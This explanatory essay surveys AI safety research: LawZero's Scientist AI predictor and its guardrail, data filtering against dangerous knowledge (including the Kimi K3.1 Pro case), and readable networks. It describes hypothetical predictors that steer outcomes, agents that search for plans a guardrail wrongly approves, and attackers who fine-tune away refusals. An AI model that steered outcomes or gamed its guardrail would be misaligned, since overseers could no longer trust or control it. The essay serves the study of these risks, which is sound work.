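*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of Scientist AI. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and no goals. Bengio and his colleagues wanted to use it to speed up scientific research, check the actions of less trustworthy AI agents, and help researchers build still more capable AI safely.

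The 2025 paper contained no equations. Its main technical claim was that the training objective would have exactly one best solution, so more computing power would bring the system closer to that solution and make it safer. The paper contrasted this with current models, which in some experiments became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power.

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turned the plan into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call the predictor "disinterested" because training gives it no stake in the effects of its answers. Their design converts source material into statements, trains a predictor on them, and checks each answer before releasing it.

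### Recording who said what

The conversion stage, called contextualisation, puts every item of training data into one of two forms. Direct measurements, the output of programs and proven theorems go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards is recorded as something that "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025", and this record is true whether or not the claim is.

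If somebody flooded the internet with pages asserting that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model, which imitates the internet, would become more likely to assert it too. A model that learns from contextualised data would only learn more about the people who make the claim, as Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scientist AI*, an overview of the design. Current models also answer questions roughly as some person would. LawZero wants users to get the system's own estimate instead, by putting questions in the form reserved for facts.

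So far, contextualisation is a list of requirements without a finished method. The July paper does not explain how to sort the contents of the internet automatically, and most of it would be classified as communication acts. The predictor would see hardly any confirmed facts about history, psychology or what people want. Bengio and colleagues try to solve this by making the predictor estimate whether each claim a source makes is true.

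### Estimating what is true

The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement deserves once someone has combined a starting estimate, called the prior, with all the evidence. In the paper's notation,

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is the context that the user supplies, $D_n$ is the training data and $P_0$ is the prior. The prior covers possible explanations of how the world works and gives simpler ones more weight.

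An invented example shows why it matters how the data records a claim. Suppose a new drug has a 20 per cent chance of working, and the manufacturer announces that it works. The manufacturer would say so with probability 0.9 if the drug worked and 0.6 if it did not. The probability that it works is now

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.27,$$

so the announcement has changed very little. Now suppose that the evidence is a trial that would succeed with probability 0.9 if the drug worked and 0.05 if it did not. The same calculation gives 0.82. A system that recorded both items as "the drug works" could not tell them apart.

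Nobody can do this calculation exactly for every statement about the world, so LawZero would train a neural network to approximate it. The training objective, $J$, measures how far the network's answers are from the posterior and is zero only when they match it everywhere. Bengio says the network can use the same architecture and raw data as current models. But it cannot start from an existing language model, because LawZero wants it to learn the difference between claims and facts from the beginning.

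A second trained component, the explainer, helps with questions too hard to answer in one step. It proposes hidden facts that might account for the data, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. When a source has claimed something, one of the proposed facts must be that the claim is true. For a mathematical conjecture, the explainer might propose a sketch of a proof, and the predictor would then estimate how likely the conjecture is to be true given that sketch. The final answer averages over several sets of proposals.

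The explainer can be creative without being trustworthy, because the predictor evaluates its suggestions. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this with a proof checker that accepts help from an untrusted prover. The comparison holds only in part, because people can inspect a proof checker, but the predictor is a large neural network. Anyone arguing that the system is safe therefore has to establish that the predictor is honest.

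### Withholding a risky answer

Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a harm the designers have named, both if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure will produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the procedure's chance of success at 55 per cent and the chance that releasing this figure will lead to harm at 30 per cent, so the system returns no prediction.

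Formally, if $p_1$ is the probability of harm after release and $p_0$ the probability after silence, the guardrail blocks the answer when

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \geq \alpha,$$

where the designers choose the threshold $\alpha$. The fractions are the odds of harm. If silence in the toxin example carried a 1 per cent risk (a figure LawZero does not give), release would multiply the odds by about 42.

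The designers can name the harm in ordinary language, which is easier than writing the exact safety specification that guaranteed safe AI requires. If "harm" has several reasonable meanings, the predictor is supposed to spread its probability across them, so that a dangerous meaning raises the estimated risk. People still have to choose the right harms, and Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have solved that problem. The rule also assumes that silence is the cautious option, which isn't always true.

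### Training that ignores consequences

An accurate predictor could still have goals. LawZero uses the example of a footballer who wants to predict a match correctly, so he forecasts that his own side will lose and then plays badly on purpose. An AI whose answers affect the world could also make its predictions come true, and it would learn to do so if training rewarded its forecasts for coming true after release.

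The design's central requirement, consequence-invariance, is meant to prevent this. Training must never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. The training data stays fixed, and the developer may not choose between versions of the predictor by how they perform after release. Later events can enter the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary records. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, which the guardrail requires.

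The authors also define the property mathematically. Consider every way of rearranging possible futures that leaves the past alone and does not change the prior probabilities. If $\sigma$ is such a rearrangement, a consequence-invariant predictor $Q$ satisfies

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x),$$

which means that it treats futures alike if nothing known in advance distinguishes them.

Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line at each turn. The probability of a step to the right equals whatever probability the predictor announces for it, except that it never falls below 1/4 or rises above 3/4. Any probability announced within that range becomes the true one, so accuracy alone does not determine what the predictor should announce. The predictor can therefore steer the marker, for example by announcing 3/4 whenever it is to the left of position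 10 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. A marker that starts at 0 will then reach 10 after 20 steps on average and hover around it, and every forecast will have been correct.

Consequence-invariance excludes this behaviour. Left and right are interchangeable here, so the predictor must give mirror-image answers at mirror-image positions. If $b(z)$ is the announced chance of a step to the right from position $z$, minus 1/2, the requirement is

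$$b(-z) = -b(z).$$

A predictor that steers towards 10 pushes right from both 5 and −5, so $b(5)$ and $b(-5)$ are both 1/4. This breaks the rule, which requires one to be −1/4 if the other is 1/4.

The paper acknowledges gaps in this protection. A predictor that always pushes the marker towards 0 satisfies the rule, because 0 is its own mirror image. The rule forbids favouring one future over another only when some symmetry connects them, and the real world is much less symmetrical than a number line. A half-trained network will also make lopsided errors and violate the rule by accident. The paper therefore applies the requirement to the training process, which must treat a predictor and its mirror image alike, but acknowledges that this is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

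### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Removing the reward for steering does not prove that training will never produce a predictor that steers. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to limit the probability of that outcome. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of the named harm by more than an agreed amount, compared with a system that never answers. Their theorem is

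$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Suppose all the predictors that random initialisation could produce, before any training, are sorted into narrow bands by their score on the objective $J$. Each band then contains predictors that are about equally far from the honest posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. The proof is that, at any moment in training, the dangerous share in every band is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over all the bands is too.

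With invented numbers, suppose that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band and that training can increase this share up to a thousandfold. The probability of a dangerous result is then at most

$$1{,}000 \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-6},$$

or one in a million. If training could increase the share a hundred-millionfold, the limit would be one in ten, which would reassure nobody. The theorem is useful only if someone can show that both factors are small, and the authors say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

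They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually damage 100 healthy users, with 100 critical turns in each conversation. To let this happen, the guardrail would have to wrongly approve the chatbot's reply 10,000 times. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error of this kind, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio gave a similar example about the game of Go in a 2025 talk. If only one move in a hundred is good at each turn, random play wins a 100-move game with probability $10^{-200}$.

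These figures depend almost entirely on errors being independent, which the paper says its theorem does not assume. Independence is also unlikely in a neural network, because the same internal features affect many answers. A predictor that had learned to underestimate slow psychological harm might make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. If one predictor in a million in some band had that flaw, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least one in a million, however many conversations the harm required. An appendix to the paper notes that dangerous predictors could be much less rare if harmful errors happened to lie in directions that the training objective barely penalises.

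The paper argues that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours danger. Any increase would have to come from an accidental link between dangerousness and something that training does respond to. This is a reasonable argument that training won't directly select for danger, but accidental links are common in machine learning, and nobody has measured them here. Measurement would be difficult because random networks are almost never accurate predictors, so researchers can't simply generate them until they have enough accurate ones to count the dangerous share. The paper suggests borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics. It adds that finding many dangerous predictors in one band could refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none could not confirm it.

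### What the argument takes for granted

The July paper also has a simpler result that does not depend on the claims about rarity. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the honest posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind its guardrail, the trained system will eventually be safe too. But this result covers only the end point of training, and developers have to use whatever system they have when the money runs out.

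Both results assume that an honest posterior would be safe to use. The guardrail does not ensure this, because it checks answers one at a time. If each answer can raise the odds of harm by up to 1 per cent and the increases compound, a thousand answers could multiply the odds by about 21,000. A real system would therefore need a limit on total risk, which is left to later work.

Safety also depends on the data, because the guardrail recognises a hazard only if the evidence in $D_n$ is good enough to reveal it. An honest predictor could therefore approve something disastrous that nobody had foreseen. The theorem does not cover such mistakes. It also does not cover people who use an honest predictor to do harm, attackers who craft misleading questions, several predictors that interact, or agents built on top of the predictor. It assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer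 the result.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, acknowledges that the case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. It also says that accuracy and safety do not trade off. That is true of the predictor's training objective, since the honest posterior is the target for both. It is less clear for the finished product, because every withheld answer makes the system less useful and an uncertain guardrail will withhold many.

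### Could hidden goals survive anyway?

A network that predicts people well must in some way represent planning and deception. Critics of the general idea worry that training could turn part of this machinery into an "inner optimiser", a process inside the network that pursues a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process could do serious harm only by producing a long series of coordinated errors, and that their bound covers these errors whatever causes them. The predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long deception harder to sustain. The reply is consistent, but it depends on the same two unmeasured factors and gives no separate evidence that inner optimisers are rare.

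A related problem is that the network may contain knowledge that its answers don't reflect. Alignment researchers call extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) argues that safety does not require a full solution. Bengio treats the predictor as a classifier that outputs "true", "false" or "unknown". With enough data and computing power, he expects its confident answers to be correct, although it may still output "unknown" for things it could have worked out. This is tolerable in a guardrail, because the system can block any action that it doesn't confidently classify as safe.

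Future harm is never certain, so Bengio rephrases the question to be about its probability. Given the data, the statement "the posterior probability of an attack is between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false, so the predictor can be confident about it without being certain that an attack will happen. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the hidden facts might drift away from the words that name them. He had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out. The July paper adds another argument against such drift, which is that a hidden fact has to help explain many paraphrases, translations and measurements at once, and a distorted meaning would fit them badly. The paper still describes the problem as only partly solved, because a network may hold information that it cannot express in words.

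### When a prediction changes the outcome

Some forecasts affect the outcome they predict. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if the published forecast of failure is below 50 per cent, because depositors stay calm, and a 90 per cent chance if the forecast is higher, because they panic. Forecasts of 5 and 90 per cent would both be correct once published, so a predictor that chose between them would largely decide whether the bank survives.

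The 2025 paper suggested avoiding this by asking about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence. The July paper instead treats publication as an action whose effects the predictor must estimate. The predictor estimates how likely failure would be after each possible announcement. Separate, ordinary code, which people can read and audit, then chooses among the forecasts that would be correct once published. The code could be written to prefer the less harmful one, in this case 5 per cent. If no forecast would be correct, the code picks the one that comes closest.

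This is an improvement because it moves the choice from the network to a place where people can inspect it. However, it also requires the predictor to answer accurately about announcements that nobody will ever make. Four months before the July paper, Fornasiere and colleagues called getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions an open problem. The July paper proposes training on small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, but it reports no attempt to do so.

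### Can a system understand the world without acting in it?

Some critics doubt that a passive predictor could do science. Observation alone often cannot show what causes what. People who carry lighters get lung cancer more often, but banning lighters would not help. Researchers separate causes from correlations by intervening, and reinforcement learning lets an AI do the same. A system that never experiments might only collect causal claims people have already made.

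This objection is too strong, because the data would include the results of experiments that people have run. A randomised trial is as informative to a reader as to the person who ran it. The July paper also builds in some causal assumptions, such as that effects do not come before their causes. The objection is stronger for new questions. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that if two theories fit the data equally well, Scientist AI will average over them rather than look for an experiment to decide between them. People would have to run that experiment, perhaps using the predictor to work out which one would be most informative. This slows LawZero down somewhat, so a competitor whose AI runs its own experiments may learn faster.

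Another criticism is that an honest answer can itself be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might propose a plan that includes building a powerful AI agent, and a hopeful user might follow it. The guardrail is supposed to catch such answers by estimating what would happen if they were released. Its success depends on which harms the designers named and how well the predictor can foresee what people will do with information. The difficulty of foreseeing this also makes it hard to formally prove that a chatbot is safe.

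### From a predictor to an agent

Companies want AI that completes tasks, which a pure predictor does not do. One answer is to keep existing agents and have the predictor check their proposed actions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now has a more ambitious plan to build an agent from the predictor itself. A program would use the predictor to estimate how likely each available action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then take one that scores well.

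*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* had described almost the same procedure as a danger. It warned that someone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results, and that without proper safeguards this could lead to a loss of human control. Bengio now believes he can keep the safety properties during the conversion.

The main obstacle is that an agent can search for plans that a guardrail wrongly approves. Suppose the guardrail approves one harmful plan in 10,000 (an invented figure). That may be acceptable for plans that turn up by chance. But a capable agent that tries 100,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass, and if it has learned to look for plans that score well, it will propose those. Bengio compares this to the way people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety rules. The accuracy results in the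 July paper do not rule this out, because they show only that confident errors become rare among the questions the system normally receives. Some questions may still produce them.

Bengio's remedy is for the predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is and to reject questions it can't answer reliably. He also wants to train the agent with a modified method based on the same kind of mathematics, rather than train an agent and a guardrail separately and let the agent learn to exploit the guardrail. This would help if the predictor's reliability estimates were accurate in the unusual situations that an agent's search leads to. The July paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work, and LawZero describes them as a current direction of research.

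### No test of a trained predictor so far

The July paper proposes experiments but reports none, and no results from a trained Scientist AI predictor could be found as of early December 2026. LawZero's list of its research included no test of one in late November, but this is weak evidence because the list also omitted the July paper. The only experimental study on the list tests whether existing language models can detect interference with their internal activity. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article from November 2026, describes the honest AI as something researchers are still building.

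Some of the proposed experiments would need fairly few resources. Researchers could ask about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, and see whether the answers differ in the right way. They could check whether estimates stay the same when they paraphrase or translate a question. To study $C_{\text{bad}}$ on a small scale, they could pick a harmless stand-in for dangerous behaviour and test whether, among equally accurate networks, anything that training responds to predicts that behaviour.

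Bengio and colleagues also suggest training an existing language model further on contextualised data. This would cost much less than training a new model from scratch, and it could show whether the method improves honesty and reasoning. But it would be a poor test of the claim that the predictor never acquires goals, because the model would already have learned to imitate people.

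## Can dangerous knowledge and bad tendencies be kept out of a model during training?

Scientist AI would need a new network, trained from scratch on specially prepared data. A less drastic proposal keeps today's training method and changes only the text that the model learns from. In data filtering, developers remove material from the training data so that the model never learns, for example, how to make a virus more contagious. Some researchers instead rewrite harmful material, or add text in which AI systems behave well, to shape what a model tends to do as well as what it knows.

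### Why suppressed knowledge comes back

A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen usually still contains the explanation, because post-training leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo the safeguards that existed in 2025 with at most a few hundred fine-tuning steps.

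Researchers have also tried to remove knowledge after training, which they call unlearning. In one method, they find the internal patterns that represent a dangerous subject and scramble them. Delaney and colleagues reported in 2024 that this reduced a model's scores on dangerous biology and hacking questions almost to the level of guessing, with little loss elsewhere. In a footnote, they predicted that filtering the training data would work less well, because a model might infer the missing information from the remaining text, and removing too much text might damage its general abilities.

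However, the two methods leave an attacker with different amounts of work. If the knowledge is still in the network, the attacker only has to disturb whatever suppresses it. To teach a model a subject it never learned, the attacker has to collect the right documents and train the model on them for long enough. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

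### A model that never studied dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed in whether, and how strictly, the researchers had filtered the training text.

According to EleutherAI's blog post on the project, *Deep Ignorance*, the filter began with a list of about 6,000 terms typical of writing about biological threats. More than nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The stricter version discarded all the rest, 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the suspect documents from the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to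 the computing needed for training.

The researchers then tested the models on harmless questions related to biological weapons. The standard multiple-choice test was a poor measure because always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

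The researchers mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, as Delaney and colleagues would have expected, but after tampering, filtering did better. The researchers fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles made circuit breaking fail but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

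This attack was stronger than any the researchers found in earlier work, but it still needed little compute, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Its 305 million tokens were less than 0.1 per cent of the number used to train the models. Filtering doesn't prevent a network from learning a subject later, so an attacker with more text and more money should eventually succeed.

One attempt to strengthen the protection failed. The researchers had an AI model rewrite the biology papers with false information, then trained the filtered models further on the results, hoping the models would learn the wrong facts. This often raised their test scores instead. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that the models formed no coherent false beliefs because the errors were invented separately for each document.

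### Filtering at Anthropic

In the same month, August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, described a similar experiment at Anthropic. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch, one with the filter and one without. They described the models only as medium-sized. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing would score 25 per cent, the filter removed

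$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33,$$

or a third of what the unfiltered model knew beyond chance. But that model knew little to begin with, so the experiment does not reveal how filtering would affect one that had mastered the subject. General knowledge, programming and prose did not suffer significantly. When the researchers made the filter stricter, ordinary chemistry and biology suffered most. They did not test whether fine-tuning could bring the knowledge back.

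The experiment also showed that it is hard to tell in advance whether a filter will work. The researchers compared several classifiers on artificial documents, and the most accurate was a large model given written instructions about what counts as harmful. But when they added it to the filter as a second check, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly *better* on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. If so, developers may have to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether a filter works, which is expensive.

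### Removing words instead of documents

A dangerous passage may be a few lines in a long and otherwise useful document. Discarding the document loses the useful text, but keeping it means the model trains on the dangerous passage too. Models can learn from even short passages. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 trained on English documents and still picked up some basic French, apparently from French phrases quoted in a few of them.

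Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens in the training data in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and either left the medical tokens in the text without training the models to predict them or replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

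They measured the effect by estimating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model did. For the largest model, this was about one 7,000th of what the filtered model had used, compared with about one 30th when they removed whole documents instead. Both effects grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for filtering the training data of much larger models. The largest filtered models scored at about chance on medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

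Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the filtered models learned this better than the unfiltered one. This result answers the objection that filtering leaves a model unable to recognise and refuse dangerous requests because it doesn't understand the danger.

Removing a narrow subject from the training data has so far done little damage to general abilities, at least in small models, which counts against one of Delaney and colleagues' reasons for doubting filters. Their other reason, that a model might work out the missing knowledge from the text that remains, is harder to dismiss. The largest model tested whose size is public had 6.9 billion parameters, and a far more capable model might work out much more.

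### Confining knowledge to a part that can be deleted

Every filter misses some dangerous text, and the text it misses can influence the whole network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that may tolerate such mistakes better. It leaves dangerous text in the training data but controls which part of the network learns from it.

In ordinary training, each example $z$ slightly changes every parameter $\theta_i$ in the direction that reduces the prediction error $\ell(z)$. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask $m_i(z)$. In a simplified form, the rule is

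$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i(z)\,\frac{\partial \ell(z)}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the developer reserves a small block of the network for virology. For a virology paper, the mask is 1 inside the block and 0 everywhere else, so only the block learns from the paper. For other text, the mask lets the rest of the network learn. After training, the developer deletes the block, and ideally the virology goes with it. The developer could also keep a complete copy for vetted researchers and publish only the reduced one.

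Shilov and colleagues developed the approach further in 2025. According to Rathi and Radford, its main promise is that it could work even when many documents are mislabelled. Once training on labelled papers has built up knowledge of virology in the block, training on an unlabelled virology paper may use and strengthen that knowledge there, instead of adding it to the rest of the network. A filter would let the unlabelled paper into the training data.

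But the developer can't control how the network organises knowledge. Rathi and Radford compare gradient routing to safeguards added after training, because both rely on the model's internal representations. If a subject shares most of its concepts with ordinary biology, knowledge of it may not stay in its block, or deleting the block may also damage the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

### Can training data improve a model's conduct?

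Removing facts doesn't obviously help with bad tendencies, because a model needs no special knowledge to flatter, deceive or insult a user. Rathi and Radford cite studies in which removing toxic text made models less toxic but also made it harder to teach them to respond to toxic questions. They found the opposite for medicine, so what works for knowledge may not work for behaviour.

Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote harmful text instead of only discarding it. One of their prompts asks an AI to turn a text into a conversation between a parent and a middle-school-age child. The parent must cover all the original ideas but rephrase anything harmful and explain why it is sensitive, and every sentence must be safe even out of context. A model trained on the result learns about the subject along with reasons for caution. These experiments used models with fewer than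 2 billion parameters. Rewriting is less suitable for text about weapons, because the model still learns the ideas, even if they are presented carefully. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that if harmful text is labelled instead of removed, a user might still trick the model into producing what it learned.

A model may also learn from its training data how an AI is supposed to behave. Much writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or resist control. A model trained to predict such text may learn to associate AI systems with this behaviour, and then behave the same way once its developer tells it that it is an AI.

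Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models misbehave noticeably more. Adding documents about AI that behaves well reduced their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

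This supports part of Bengio's diagnosis, that models pick up aims and habits from the text they imitate. It also suggests an easy remedy, since developers could add such documents without changing anything else about training. How much this would help is uncertain, because the models were small and a good score on a test of conduct doesn't establish that an agent would behave well over a long task in which cheating would help it succeed. A model may also have learned what a good AI would answer without acquiring any lasting tendency to act that way.

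Chen and colleagues suggest going further and removing research papers that explain how an AI could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. A model trained this way might be less able to plan such behaviour and less inclined to try. It would presumably also be less useful to safety researchers, who increasingly use AI models in their own work.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI provided a rare comparison from a leading open-weight model. The company's earlier model, Kimi K3, was already better at hacking than any previous open-weight model, but well behind the best American ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that British and American government testers found its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

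The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became steadily better at breaking into software as Moonshot trained it. Moonshot's explanation, as summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), is that it had not set out to build a hacking tool, and that the ability came from security material in the general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. Before releasing the model, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

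The company then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the core of the Linux operating system. The model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by an attacker, with the usual defences switched on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version 81 per cent, while K3 had solved 33.3 per cent.

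The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the score still rose by 47.7 points from one model to the next, compared with 57.2 points without the removal, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase. An attacker who downloads the released model gets a far better hacking tool than K3.

Moonshot started filtering late, so its result doesn't show that filtering fails. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, which means it had already been trained on whatever K3's pretraining data contained about hacking. It may have learned the basics before the filtering began. Nobody has published a comparable test in which a developer filtered the training data for a model of this size from the beginning.

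Still, an earlier start might not have helped much. To exploit a flaw in software, a model has to understand what the program does, notice where it goes wrong and keep trying until something works. Repairing software takes the same skills. Biology may be easier to filter, because a model cannot deduce from general intelligence alone which mutation made a virus spread through the air. Researchers had to discover that in a laboratory, and a filter can remove their report from the training data.

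Even a good filter may only delay a dangerous ability. Suppose that filtering makes a model as weak in some subject as an unfiltered model trained with $S$ times less computing, and that developers use $g$ times more computing each year. Filtered models then reach the level of today's unfiltered ones after

$$\frac{\log S}{\log g} \text{ years.}$$

If computing power grew fivefold every year (a rate invented for illustration), Rathi and Radford's factor of 30 for filtering documents would mean a delay of about two years, and their factor of 7,000 for filtering tokens would mean about five and a half. The delay would be longer if the factor kept growing with model size, as it did in their experiments, and shorter for a skill such as hacking, which a model can partly acquire by getting better at everything else.

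According to Maier, Moonshot aims only to avoid releasing an open-weight model that can do more than any existing system, not to prevent the ability altogether. The company says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that free access also helps defenders, such as people who maintain old programs that rarely get a security check. Its position has some merit, especially as DeepSeek's rival open-weight model scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so an attacker would gain little from choosing K3.1 Pro. But a standard based on the strongest closed model allows open-weight models to become more dangerous every time that model improves.

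### What a filter cannot keep out

A model trained on data with dangerous information filtered out can still use that information if a user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and put a passage containing the answer before each one. The filtered models answered them well. Circuit breaking helped because it hinders a model from using such information even when it is in the prompt, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. But every defence they tried failed when they both fine-tuned the models and supplied the passages.

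They point out that if a search engine can find the dangerous passage, so can the attacker, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for an agent that can find fifty papers, reconcile them and explain to a novice why an experiment failed. As agents do more of their own research, the knowledge a model retains from training will matter less.

For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. The developer could train a model without the dangerous material and connect it to a library of that material only for users it has vetted, such as vaccine researchers. With an open-weight model, anyone can connect the model to such a library.

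Filtering out dangerous knowledge can also make a model less useful for vaccine research, where defence and attack rely on the same knowledge. Developers can choose how much to remove, but a stricter filter takes more from legitimate users, which is one reason companies hesitate to filter.

Mistakes become harder to avoid as the data grows. EleutherAI's filter sorted more than 400 million documents. If a million of them had contained relevant material and the filter had caught 99 per cent, it would still have missed 10,000, and models that learn efficiently may need only a few examples. A list of English terms will also miss much of the relevant material in other languages. Developers can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious, though this also removes more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this approach makes even a poor classifier effective, provided that the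 developer spends enough on computing.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well companies handle these problems. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies reveal little about pretraining because they fear competitors and copyright claims. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mentioned filtering, but none explained exactly what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

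## Can models be built so that people can read how they work?

Developers who filter training data have to test the trained model to find out whether the filter worked, because they cannot tell what it has learned by inspecting the network. Interpretability researchers are trying to make this possible. Most take a finished network and try to explain it, but a few change how they build or train the network so that its parts correspond to ideas people recognise.

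A readable model is not inherently safer by Kletz's standard, because a plan to deceive someone is just as harmful when people can read it. But reading a model could provide evidence that tests cannot. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its network still contains whatever makes it behave differently at other times, and an inspector who could read the whole network would find it.

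### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

A neural network is made of units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. If every neuron stood for one concept, people could read a network by listing which neurons were active. But many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A concept may also involve many neurons, so finding one "cat neuron" would not show everything the network does with cats.

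The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network packs in more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons can hold three concepts if the network represents them by the pairs of outputs

$$(1,\ 0), \qquad (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each of the two outputs by the matching number in that concept's pair and adds the results. The sum is about 1 if the concept is present and about −0.5 if one of the others is, so the layer can tell the concepts apart as long as they rarely occur together. But a person who watches only the first neuron sees it react to all three concepts.

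Researchers have tried to undo this packing with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. The features are often readable, but the rewriting loses information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activity at a single layer with the best rewriting then available usually made a model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. Other tools have a different weakness, which is that they can detect information in a network's activity that the network doesn't use.

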